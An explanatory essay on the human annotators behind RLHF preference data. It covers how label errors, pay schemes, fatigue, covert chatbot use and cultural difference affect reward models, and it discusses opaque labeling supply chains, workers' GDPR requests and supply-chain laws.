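Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to complain to her landlord about a broken heater, and the chatbot writes two replies, one blunt and the other longer and more polite. Eight of ten annotators prefer the polite one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual next steps. The developer combines the annotators' choices, for example by majority vote, and uses many such results to train a reward model, which can score any answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

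Most reward models use a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a prediction about people:

chance that people prefer B to A = 1 / (1 + exp(score of A − score of B))

The formula gives 50% if the two scores are equal and 80% if the polite reply scores about 1.39 higher than the blunt one. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

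The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read, so a mistake in the labels can affect replies that no annotator saw. Developers limit the damage by penalizing the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the annotators' choices, but they depend on the same labels.

### Random errors and shared errors

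Suppose that 80% of people really do prefer the polite reply, but some annotators click the wrong one. If *p* is the true share and a fraction *e* of the labels come out reversed, the developer sees:

observed share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.15, this is 0.68 + 0.03, or 71%. Annotators would reverse 15% of labels if they answered 30% of the questions by tossing a coin, because half of the tosses would match what they would have chosen anyway. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models carelessness this way and cites noise above 20% in many preference datasets, though some of that may be honest disagreement.

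A 71% preference is harder to detect than an 80% one because it is closer to an even split. Its distance from 50% is 21 points instead of 30. The number of labels needed for the same certainty is inversely proportional to the square of that distance, so the developer needs about twice as many labels, since (30/21)² ≈ 2.

| Share of labels reversed | Share that seems to prefer the polite reply | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
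|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 5% | 77% | 1.2 times |
| 15% | 71% | 2 times |
| 25% | 65% | 4 times |
| 40% | 56% | 25 times |

A company can often afford to make up for random errors by buying more labels. In the earlier cost example, a usable label cost about 21 cents at the low-wage site and 68 cents at the high-wage one. Suppose 15% of the low-wage site's accepted labels were wrong and the high-wage site made no mistakes. Buying twice as many labels from the low-wage site would raise the cost there to about 42 cents, still much less than 68. So random errors alone give the company little reason to improve conditions or move the work back.

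Collecting more labels does not remove an error that many annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show why with a simple model in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If 20% of the labels come from people whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the polite reply, the average moves by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points, and an even split looks like a 53% preference for the polite reply. A million labels would still show 53%, but the developer would be more confident in that incorrect result.

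Three points correspond to a score difference of just 0.12, but training can amplify it. In their model, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of producing the favored reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot's behavior. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, the odds more than triple.

The order of questions on a form can also cause shared errors. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They labeled 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Hiring more annotators to fill in the same form would not have removed the difference.

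### Speed under piece rates

Much platform work pays by the task, which gives people a reason to hurry. The best experiment on this is *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, in which Mao, Kamar and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's labor platform to examine graphs of stars' brightness and mark the brief dips that occur when a planet passes in front. The researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they knew the right answers. They randomly assigned 356 workers to three kinds of pay and set the rates so that hourly earnings would be similar.

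| Pay scheme | Seconds per graph | Marks that were correct | Dips found | Average hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the minute | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | $4.80 |
| By the graph | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% | $5.58 |
| By the mark | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% | $4.80 |

Workers paid per minute took over 60% longer than those paid per graph and were more accurate. Workers paid per mark drew about 40% more marks than the per-minute group, and more of their marks were wrong. Some may honestly have seen more dips because they had a reason to look for them.

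The slower work also cost more. At these rates, a graph cost the researchers about 4.6 cents when they paid by the minute and 3.3 cents when they paid by the graph. Workers paid by the minute were inactive 15% of the time, compared with 10% for those paid by the graph, so some of the extra money paid for idle time rather than more careful work. A company that could tolerate a few more mistakes might reasonably choose the piece rate.

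Piece rates don't always lower quality. Mao and colleagues cite a study of an American windshield company that became 44% more productive after switching from hourly wages to piece rates, under a policy that discouraged careless work. Data platforms discourage careless work by refusing to pay for poor labels, but this is harder to do fairly when the label depends on taste.

The astronomy experiment's results may not carry over to chatbot replies, because it dates from 2013 and its task, spotting dips in starlight, has correct answers. An annotator in a hurry might skim two replies and choose the longer one because it looks more thorough. If many annotators did this, their errors would all favor longer replies, which is worse for the developer than the same number of random errors.

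### Fatigue and distress

Long annotation projects can get worse as they go on. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labeled more than 3,500 tweets in their mother tongue, Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last.

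Two of the students also began giving the same label many times in a row, which suggests they were labeling without much thought. But speed does not explain the decline in agreement, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and were no longer speeding up when it fell most sharply.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. When all three labeled it within a minute, agreement was 0.98, and when more than a day separated them, it was 0.65. The researchers note that later batches overlapped with tests and the end of the semester, when the students spread their work over more days.

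This is useful evidence of a decline but weak evidence that fatigue caused it. Nobody randomly assigned the students to rest or overwork, and there were only three of them. They may also have been sitting together when they labeled the same tweets in the same minute. The software hid their answers from one another but could not stop them from talking. If they conferred at first and later stopped, that would explain part of the fall in agreement.

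The evidence on distress is weaker still. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that workers under prolonged strain may come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately and delay practical advice. The strain could carry over from labeling abusive material or come from the preference work itself, when users write about suicide or violence. Their paper proposes an audit but does not measure this effect, and its numbers, including the 20% and 15 points above, are illustrative.

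One part of the audit would compare how models answer people in distress with how they answer neutral questions. Extra warmth only toward people in distress would fit the hypothesis, but a company might also have trained that warmth deliberately. A more direct test would track whether individual annotators' preferences shift as they view more disturbing material, but only the companies and their suppliers have those records. Public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, including work in Nairobi, so it is reasonable to look for an effect on preference feedback but too early to assume one.

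According to the audit paper, annotators in the same office may make similar mistakes because they share a supervisor, a schedule and a stream of material, so 1,000 of them can provide much less information than 1,000 unconnected people. If they work in groups of 200 and their answers have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody has measured this correlation for preference feedback.

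### Fear of rejection

When a client can refuse to pay for a label, or a platform can close a worker's account, her safest choice is to give the answer she thinks the client expects. If she is comparing two replies and one contains an arithmetic mistake, this pressure may make her more careful. But if she is asked which reply is kinder, she gives her guess about what the client expects instead of her own opinion, which is what the client is paying for.

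In the astronomy experiment, many workers stopped early because they doubted the quality of their work. Some feared that the researchers would reject it, which would cost them their pay and lower the approval rating they needed for other jobs. So fear of rejection led some workers to quit, but the experiment did not test whether those who kept working under the same fear began to guess.

Companies often look for careless annotators by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of hidden check with 90 annotators. One kind looked just like an ordinary comparison but had a clear answer, and the other contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The realistic checks were better at separating annotators who answered the remaining questions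 accurately from those who did not. This result does not show that paying a bonus for passing the checks makes people more accurate.

The same paper explains why even good checks have limits. Suppose the company pays a bonus to anyone who passes. As it adds more check questions, a careful annotator becomes almost certain to pass, so she can reduce her effort until she is only just above the pass mark. Adding checks therefore helps the company less than it would if annotators' effort stayed the same.

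The choice of check questions also matters. The researchers picked comparisons on which an existing reward model was most certain. In most of the datasets they examined, people had agreed with the model on more than 90% of these comparisons. Such questions are good for catching annotators who answer at random. But an annotator with a sincere but unusual opinion may look careless on them, and people who need the work will learn to answer as the majority does.

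*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves. This check allows for unusual preferences, but an annotator who always chose the longer reply would also pass.

### Covert use of chatbots

Low piece rates also give people a reason to let a chatbot do the work. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's platform to summarize research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text, and trained a program to recognize chatbot writing. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a chatbot.

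*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used chatbots on a similar summary-writing task. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. But workers who were asked not to use them wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords, so the chatbots had probably been improving some of the work.

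Both estimates are old and cover writing tasks. Chatbots have since become much better and more common, so annotators may use them more now. But choosing between two short replies takes a single click, so a chatbot saves less effort there than it does in writing. An annotator comparing two long technical answers has more reason to ask a chatbot which is better. If hundreds of annotators consult the same chatbot, their ratings will share its biases, and the developer won't get the human judgment it paid for.

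### Pay, bonuses and clear instructions

The evidence that better pay produces better labels is mixed. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) hired 307 people to judge from 100 photographs whether each building entrance was free of barriers for a wheelchair user. One group received only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help. A second received detailed rules, such as a maximum curb height of two centimeters and a handrail on every ramp, and a third received an incomplete version of those rules. Within each group, the researchers randomly offered some people a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

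The bonus had a small effect. People who could earn it were right 80.1% of the time, against 78.2% for the rest. Clear rules made a much bigger difference, with 85.6% accuracy against 74.9% under the general standard. The rules also added less time per photograph, about 15% against 27% for the bonus. Accuracy was highest, at 86.7%, when people had both clear rules and the bonus.

Annotators given the detailed rules scored higher partly because of how the researchers defined a correct answer. One researcher had labeled the photographs using those rules, so these annotators had the criteria they were graded on. Someone with only the general standard might reasonably accept a gentle ramp without a handrail, and the researchers would count that as a mistake. This is still the right measure for a company that wants annotators to apply its own policy, but a poor one for a company that wants to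 know what wheelchair users think.

Other experiments have found different effects of pay. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), 800 workers, split into four pay groups of 200, looked for differences between pictures. Higher pay improved their work, and a bonus for good performance improved it most. Workers seemed to take more care because they had more pay to lose if their work was rejected. The researchers did not think gratitude explained the improvement, because a surprise bonus had no such effect.

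*DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which presents a crowdsourcing tool, cites studies in which the quality of work rose with pay, rose and then fell, or, in several cases, stayed the same. In a well-known experiment by Mason and Watts, higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better.

Cutting pay may be worse for quality than paying a low rate from the start. Mao and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun in which the size of a performance payment did not affect quality by itself, but quality rose when the payment increased during a session and fell when it decreased. If this also holds for AI feedback, cuts like Mercor's, from $21 an hour to $16, could harm the data as well as the workers.

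A company that cares only about accuracy should usually rewrite its instructions before it raises pay. Higher pay may not improve labels enough to persuade a buyer to fund it, so the case for decent wages has to rest mainly on what workers are owed.

### Poor conditions and cultural difference

When annotators in one country give different labels, a company may conclude that they are worse at the job. Some evidence supports this view. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) reported that workers in India were 5.3% less accurate than workers in the United States at marking the centers of cells in images. Cells have real centers, so this was a difference in accuracy, not taste.

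But nationality is a poor explanation for the difference. Workers in two countries can differ in their screens, internet connections, experience and command of the language of the instructions. Researchers mostly blamed power cuts and old computers for the poor quality that led one platform to limit Venezuelans' access to tasks. One experiment with cell images, done more than a decade ago, doesn't justify assuming that annotators in poorer countries do worse work today. Instructions also matter, and clear ones made a difference of more than ten points in the wheelchair study.

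Companies can partly tell the effects of working conditions from those of culture by improving the conditions and asking the same annotators again. Differences in their ratings that came from haste, bad equipment or vague instructions should shrink. If the annotators have a different idea of what is rude or harmful, that difference should remain, and the company would be wrong to correct it.

Research by Sap and colleagues, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite, found that annotators' beliefs and identities affect what they label as toxic. Cross-cultural studies suggest that norms about showing emotion and giving support vary between populations, which can affect whether a reply seems appropriate. People within a country also disagree a lot, so one Kenyan annotator cannot represent all Kenyans.

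The Setswana tweets show how subtle the judgments can be. Most of the students' disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Political comments in Setswana are often indirect or ironic, so a statement of fact can also be a criticism. An outsider who missed the irony every time might label the tweets more consistently but less accurately.

Leaving countries out therefore creates its own bias. In the landlord example, suppose 70% of people in one country prefer the polite reply but only 40% do in another. If the first country supplies 90% of the annotators, 67% of all annotators will prefer the polite reply. If each country supplies half, 55% will. A company cannot correct this by collecting more labels from the first country, however well it treats the annotators there. NVIDIA drew most of its general preference feedback from the United States, Britain and Canada, so that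 feedback could have this bias.

Hiring people in poorer countries does not automatically bring their views into the feedback. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an estimate that about half of OpenAI's annotators were from the Philippines or Bangladesh. They also report that OpenAI selected annotators for an early model partly by how much they agreed with one another. Both points are second-hand and probably describe a small, early workforce. But a Filipino annotator who has to match the majority, or follow rules written in San Francisco, may contribute little of her own view.

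### Three roles for an annotator

Whether an annotator should contribute her own view depends on what the company has hired her to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In extension, the annotator applies the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. For example, a worker might sort replies according to a company's safety policy. Her job is to guess what the client wants, and the company can test her against its own answers and overrule her when she gets one wrong.

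An annotator who supplies evidence knows something that the designers do not. A pediatrician can tell the designers whether a dose is safe, and a Kenyan can help them learn what Kenyans find offensive. Agreement among pediatricians is a good sign because the question has a factual answer, but agreement matters less among Kenyans because the company is trying to learn how their opinions vary, which a majority vote would hide.

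Authority means that the annotators' decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers think it is mistaken. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. This only makes sense if the annotators are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to follow their decisions. Ordinary data workers aren't such a sample. They are the people who happened to need the work and have a computer. In Egypt, for example, three quarters of the platform workers surveyed were men.

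One objection to giving annotators an authority role is that they answer to the company that pays them. Coyne replies that organizations can make a body independent, as governments do with some agencies. That is true in principle, but an agency would not be independent if its members lost their income whenever they disagreed with the government. Data workers whose client can reject their answers without explanation are in much the same position.

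Poor protection does the most damage when a company wants an independent opinion. A frightened annotator may still apply a rulebook well, but she is a much less useful source on what her community thinks, because she has a reason to hide it.

### How far AI has replaced human labels

AI already does most of the scoring during training. Reward models score answers in place of annotators, and AI models grade answers against experts' rubrics. Developers have not published enough to reliably estimate how often AI also makes the original comparisons or writes the standards, though in 2026 Coyne still called training on human feedback the dominant technique for aligning chatbots.

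AI labels can cost far less than human ones. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how language researchers describe their annotators. People first labeled 41 papers, at an estimated cost of €6,300 in staff time, or about €154 a paper. The researchers then tested six AI models against these labels. The best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched them 79.9% of the time, slightly more often than two people matched each other (79.2%). It then processed 1,603 more papers for €8,300, or about €5 a paper.

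This was close to an ideal task for AI because the papers were in English and the questions were mostly about facts, such as how many annotators took part. The researchers also needed the human labels to find out which model they could trust. Preference feedback about politeness has no comparable set of correct answers, so a model that agreed with the majority could still be wrong about what everyone else prefers.

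AI did much worse on the Setswana tweets. The best model there, GPT-5, scored 62.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to positive, negative and neutral tweets. Newer models may do better, but developers would still need Setswana speakers to find out.

An AI annotator doesn't get tired or worry about losing its account, so replacing people with AI could remove several of the errors described above. But it would also replace many people's judgments with those of a single model. If that model misreads Setswana irony or always favors longer replies, the same mistake can appear in every label it produces, and running it again will not reveal the problem. Developers will still need some human feedback as a check, and that check will work better if the people providing it can disagree without losing their pay.

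## Who can see into the supply chain

An AI company may not know who its annotators are, and they often know just as little about the company. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies data work, told Rest of World, in an interview excerpted by BHRRC, that people at big companies sometimes don't know how many workers they have. A company that doesn't know who its annotators are can't find out whether they can disagree without losing their pay.

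Appen, the labeling company that Oskarina Fuentes joined in Venezuela, held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, according to Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by TBIJ reporters. Two of the contracts mentioned Somali. Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child, was living in a refugee camp in Kenya when he transcribed Somali recordings for Appen. He did not know who the client was, and the platform hid even the project manager's name. A man who managed teams of Somali workers knew that some of his projects were for military agencies, but he could not always find out what the data were for. When the reporters filed freedom-of-information requests, one military unit sent 720 pages, all blacked out. The reporters could not establish whether Ismail's transcriptions went to the military.

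GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* describes an earlier TBIJ investigation with a similar finding. Workers in East Africa and South Asia had unknowingly labeled images for face recognition systems that helped suppress dissent in Russia.

People who sell data about themselves may not know who is buying it. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes a project nicknamed "Spoofy Doo", which paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that looked like security camera footage. Another project bought photos and short videos of people's identity documents, paying Americans $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. Neither project named its client. Consent gives little protection to people who sell images of their identity documents without knowing who will receive them, even if the price is fair.

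### One warning and the places where it can stop

Suppose an annotator in Nairobi is rating a chatbot's medical answers under instructions to prefer short, reassuring replies. She notices that this rewards an answer telling a man with chest pain to rest until morning, and that some conversations include patients' full names. Her employer is a subcontractor of a larger supplier to the AI company.

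A worker who sees a problem may decide not to mention it. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 63 people answered a question about problems at work. Of these, 52 selected fear of reprisal for speaking up as a problem, and 42 selected strict confidentiality agreements. These shares may be too high because a union recruited the respondents, but anyone whose contract comes up for renewal every few months has a reason to keep quiet.

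If she does tell her team leader, he may not know whether the instruction is a mistake or is what the client wants. He also has targets to meet. One manager in the same research had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day.

The subcontractor's managers may not want to annoy the client. Silva found that a single technology company can account for 14 to 48% of a supplier's revenue. The managers might pass the warning on as a routine question about whether replies have to be short, without mentioning the chest pain. At the AI company, the question would probably reach the staff who buy the data, and they would have to recognize that their safety and privacy colleagues should see it.

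To reach the safety staff, an annotator's warning must go through the team leader, the subcontractor's managers, the supplier and the buyers, which makes five handoffs. If each person passed on 80% of warnings, about a third would arrive (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is illustrative, but it shows how a chain of fairly conscientious people can lose most of what an annotator notices. Shorter chains should lose less. The French canteen start-up answered its Malagasy team leaders' questions over a chat channel, so outsourcing does not have to cut a company off from its annotators.

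The annotator could also go to a regulator or a journalist, but she may know only the project's nickname. Appen's terms tell workers not to discuss confidential information in outside groups or chats. A former Sama worker told Arends (2026, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*) that after Swedish newspapers reported on the smart-glasses footage, managers looked for the source and threatened to "deal with" whoever it was. The worker also said that Meta had emptied the work queues by around midnight. That may have been a sensible way to stop more people from seeing private recordings, but looking for the source could only discourage workers from reporting problems in the future. Neither Meta nor Sama responded to Arends.

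### Checking the work and checking the AI

The warning about chest pain concerns the AI system and the people who use it. If the annotator had reported unpaid overtime, that would have been a labor problem. Passing one kind of check is little evidence that a company would pass the other. Well-paid employees can label images for a repressive government, and a reliable product can depend on people who earn less than the minimum wage.

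Poor working conditions can cause problems in an AI system that are hard to trace. Dias found Brazilians who were paid about 10 cents for each post or advertisement they checked for Meta through Appen. They had to check 40 an hour, and many turned to ChatGPT for help. A labor inspector might notice the low pay, and someone testing the system might notice strange errors. To connect the two, an investigator would need to know both how long the workers had for each item and which labels they produced. ARI (2025), a US AI policy group, treats the integrity of such data as a security issue because companies are building AI into industry and infrastructure.

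### Using European law to recover contracts

Some workers cannot even see their own employment records. The European Union's GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) tested whether moderators in Africa could use that right to get contracts their employers had never given them.

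Five people made requests and took part as co-researchers. Three were in Kenya and had worked for Teleperformance, and two were in Nigeria and had worked for Sama. Teleperformance is headquartered in Paris and Sama has an office in the Netherlands, so the workers had grounds to invoke European law.

Each worker read their former employer's privacy policy and listed the data they remembered the company collecting. They first asked the company to confirm that it held data about them, then requested specific categories. If something was missing, they followed up to three times, citing their fundamental rights in the last letter. Under the GDPR, a company has one month to respond, or three in complex cases. The process ran from November 2024 to March 2025.

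Both companies refused at first, arguing that Kenyan law applied. They sent some of the data after the workers pointed to the companies' European operations. No court or regulator decided who was right about the law, so another company might still refuse.

Teleperformance made people use an online form and answered from a no-reply address. One link it sent was broken. It also offered access to payslips, but two of the three workers had lost their passwords when they left the company, and the other could not download anything. One worker received a contract, another received an appointment letter with the terms of the job, and one received neither.

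Sama accepted requests by email and sent much fuller files, including contracts and non-disclosure agreements. One worker's agreement arrived without its second page, which contained eight of the 17 clauses, and Sama supplied the page only after another request.

These documents help explain why the work is hard to see from outside. One Teleperformance moderator had the title "Swahili customer service representative", and the company had said when hiring them that the job was only translation. An inspector searching the payroll for content moderators would have missed this person. The contracts also left managers a lot of freedom. Teleperformance's contracts set 45 to 48 hours a week and let managers require more. Both Teleperformance and Sama offered bonuses of up to 20% of salary for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify. Sama extended one worker's contract by a single week.

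Sama's non-disclosure agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations. They remained in force for five years after the job ended and allowed Sama to seek a court order against a worker who broke them. Tighanimine and colleagues read the agreements as barring workers from discussing even their own hours and tasks. A court might not enforce them that far, but a worker who cannot afford a lawyer has no safe way to find out.

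Five people who had already spoken out publicly are too few to show how common such terms are. The audit is better evidence that workers can obtain documents an employer has kept from them, at least if they have expert help and a few months. They also need to ask early, because Teleperformance said it deleted attendance records and performance reviews 12 or 20 months after a person left. The moderators dismissed in 2023 have waited much longer than that for a judgment.

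Voluntary scrutiny can also lead a company to change its policies. When Fairwork first assessed Sama, the company met none of the thresholds. It then made 24 policy changes and scored five out of ten in 2023, but its score fell to three in the follow-up.

### Three maps of the industry

Researchers have also tried to find out which companies buy from which suppliers. For their map of Africa, Pidoux and colleagues began with what members of a moderators' union knew from their jobs, then searched company websites for offices, clients and staff numbers. They needed this knowledge because firms change their names and sometimes describe labeling as call-center work. Silva used media reports, union statements and company publications. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) presents a map by Cunyan Ma, an undergraduate, who combined existing databases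 with her own list of labeling firms' offices.

| Map | Coverage | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Pidoux and colleagues | 17 firms operating in 43 African countries | Mostly reflects East and West Africa; information on clients for only seven firms |
| Silva | At least 30 intermediaries for five technology companies, including 18 for Amazon and 15 each for Google and Microsoft | Public sources only, so the list is probably incomplete |
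| Brown University | 13 labeling firms, 141 customers and 31 countries | Offices stand in for workers, so people who work from home are easy to miss |

The supplier counts for Amazon, Google and Microsoft add up to 48, but Silva's list has only 30 companies, so many suppliers must work for more than one of these rivals. The African map's staff numbers are much less reliable. They include over three million employees for Africashore, which cannot be right, and 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria, which may be the parent company's worldwide total.

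All three maps help identify who is involved, but none shows how much work went to each country or when it moved, so they are weak evidence on *level* and *direction*. GIZ points out that AI companies have no equivalent of the public supplier lists and independent checks that followed the deadly 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza garment factories in Bangladesh.

### What developers publish about annotators

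AI developers could fill many of these gaps themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 of them on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. One item covers the workers behind a developer's five largest sources of new human-made data. To earn the point, the developer has to disclose how they are paid, where they are and what labor protections they have. Other items cover the sources themselves and the instructions given to workers.

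These items belong to a group of 12 on how developers acquire data. IBM scored 100% on the group and AI21 Labs 92%, but Google and Meta scored 33%, Anthropic 25%, Amazon 17% and OpenAI 8%. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. The group also covers web crawling and licensed data, so a middling score does not show how much a developer disclosed about annotators. Developers earn points for describing their practices, good or bad, so a high score does not mean good working conditions. In the 2024 edition, several companies answered the questions about human labor by stating that they used none.

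Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model that describes its abilities, risks and safety tests. Wan and colleagues found that these documents often omit even basic facts, such as the model's size. Public summaries of training data may not add much about workers. As *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes, California's AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary of the datasets, and the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement. A developer could describe a dataset in general terms without mentioning what its annotators earned.

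Companies also keep most of their own investigations private. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that none of the major technology companies it assessed disclosed the results of their human rights impact assessments. Some findings do become public. According to Silva, Microsoft's assessment of its AI supply chain identified low wages, unpaid labor and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers.

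An auditor would need much more detail, and no single company may have all of it.

| Question | Records an auditor would need | Who probably has them |
|---|---|---|
| Did workers earn at least the minimum wage? | Payslips, hours worked, unpaid waiting and rejected tasks | Outsourcing firm or labor platform |
| Did they have enough time to judge carefully? | Time per task, targets and breaks | Supplier and lead company |
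| Did the instructions cause harmful labels? | Every version of the instructions, and the labels made under each | Lead company |
| What happened to workers' warnings? | Each warning, who received it and what they did | Scattered along the chain |

The former Sama worker told Arends that Meta's software tracked productivity and bathroom breaks, while Sama recorded attendance. A lead company can therefore track a worker's time away from her desk without knowing her pay. GIZ notes that supply-chain laws do not require companies to disclose task logs, pay rates or rejected work, so an auditor may have to rely on the companies' cooperation.

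### Companies' reasons for secrecy

Some of this secrecy protects users. Annotators may see their private conversations, and a non-disclosure agreement discourages them from sharing these. Secrecy also protects real trade secrets, because labeling instructions can reveal what a developer is trying to improve, and many suppliers also work for its competitors. After Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI in 2025, Google cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about its strategy.

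Other reasons for secrecy are weaker. Wan and colleagues observe that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from being open about their training data. A company's wish to avoid lawsuits is understandable, but it is a poor reason to keep information from a regulator. Neither trade secrets nor users' privacy can justify refusing a worker a copy of her own contract.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator would address most of the legitimate concerns. Officials could see suppliers' names, pay records and instructions without publishing them. They would rarely need users' conversations, and when they did, the company could remove names or let inspectors view a sample on its premises. Someone might still leak the documents, and a court might order the regulator to hand them over. Drug companies accept similar risks when they give regulators confidential information about their products.

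A confidential file would not have helped Ismail, who wanted to know what his transcriptions were for. If they were for military speech recognition, knowing that would have been enough for him to decide whether to do the work, even without the client's name. The public could also learn how many annotators worked in each country and roughly what they earned without seeing any instructions. NVIDIA has already published the locations of the annotators behind one of its datasets. IBM's score suggests that developers can disclose much more than most do, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and may gain more from openness than a company with a consumer chatbot.

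The regulator would also have to check what companies told it, since workers who requested their own files often got incomplete ones. It would need to compare pay records with what workers remember, and workers would need to be able to talk without fear of a lawsuit. A non-disclosure agreement could still forbid an annotator from showing a user's medical details to a friend while leaving her free to tell the regulator she had seen them.

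## Rules that could stop or redirect the movement

An annotator who reports unpaid overtime or leaked medical records to a regulator will achieve little unless a law makes a company responsible. That law could come from the country where she works, a country where the AI company is based or sells its products, or a treaty that many countries have joined. A company can avoid some but not all of these laws by moving the work.

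In the earlier cost example, a 5-cent rule at Site A alone gave buyers a reason to move to Site C, where wages were the same. If the buyer's home country instead imposed the 5 cents wherever the buyer had its labels made, A and C would both cost about 29 cents per usable label, and moving would save nothing. But a rival from a country without such a law would still pay 21 cents, so the work might stay in the same country but be done for the rival.

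### Laws where the work is done

Kenya's courts have applied local law extensively to foreign technology companies, for example by letting moderators sue Meta and ordering World to delete iris scans. Some Kenyan politicians want to limit such lawsuits. A Business Laws (Amendment) Bill that came before the Senate in 2024 proposed to make the outsourcing firm, rather than its foreign client, responsible for its employees' claims. The bill covered outsourced business services in general, including labeling and moderation. That December, President William Ruto told people in the industry that the law had changed and nobody would take them to court again, but the moderators' cases continued.

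A rule like the one in the bill gives clients no reason to leave a country, since it protects them at workers' expense. Sama is being wound up, so a former employee who could sue only Sama might win her case and collect nothing.

Stricter local rules help workers only while the work stays where those rules apply. When India's consent rules take effect in 2027, they will test whether the work stays there.

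The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, also depends on where people work. It covers online tasks, so it applies to someone labeling images from an apartment in Madrid even if the platform is American. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. They must presume that platform workers are employees when the facts indicate that the platform controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. A person, not software, must make any decision to close an account.

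The French platform workers whom Tubaro and colleagues compared with Malagasy office staff had no employment contracts and could use these rules to argue that they are employees. The rules do not protect a worker in Venezuela on a European platform, even if the client is French. If European workers became too expensive, the platform could send their tasks to workers in Caracas.

### Laws that follow the company

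Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to prevent serious human rights abuses in their supply chains. The duty applies to French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, and covers their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. If a company neglects this duty, the people harmed as a result can sue it. The law covers all industries, including data work, but the start-ups that buy labels from Madagascar are far too small for it to apply to them.

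Teleperformance, however, is French and very large, so the duty extends to its moderation business in Accra, even though the client, Meta, is American. In 2019 the rights group Sherpa and the union federation UNI Global Union sent Teleperformance a formal notice demanding that it do more to protect workers abroad. Moving a contract from Nairobi to Accra does not take Teleperformance outside French law, but Meta could avoid that law by hiring a contractor that isn't French.

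Germany's supply-chain law requires companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country to look for problems such as illegally low wages in their own operations and at direct suppliers. Further down the chain, they have to act only when they have concrete signs of a violation. A German carmaker that buys labeled street scenes must check the labeling company, but it does not have to investigate that company's subcontractors until it learns of a problem. Workers' warnings can easily get lost before they reach the buyer, so this condition leaves out many of the people who most need protection.

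The German law also affects a small part of the market. German clients bought only about 2% of the freelance projects that Braesemann and Marpe examined, and most clients on such platforms are probably too small for the law to cover. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill that would end the annual reports the law requires from companies and limit fines to serious violations.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive could reach more of the large AI companies. As adopted in 2024, it would eventually have applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, but the EU raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion before the directive applied to anyone. Non-EU companies are covered if their turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, as it does for Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Companies must comply from July 2029.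 The directive covers suppliers that help develop a product, and labeling is part of developing an AI system, although the directive does not single out data work.

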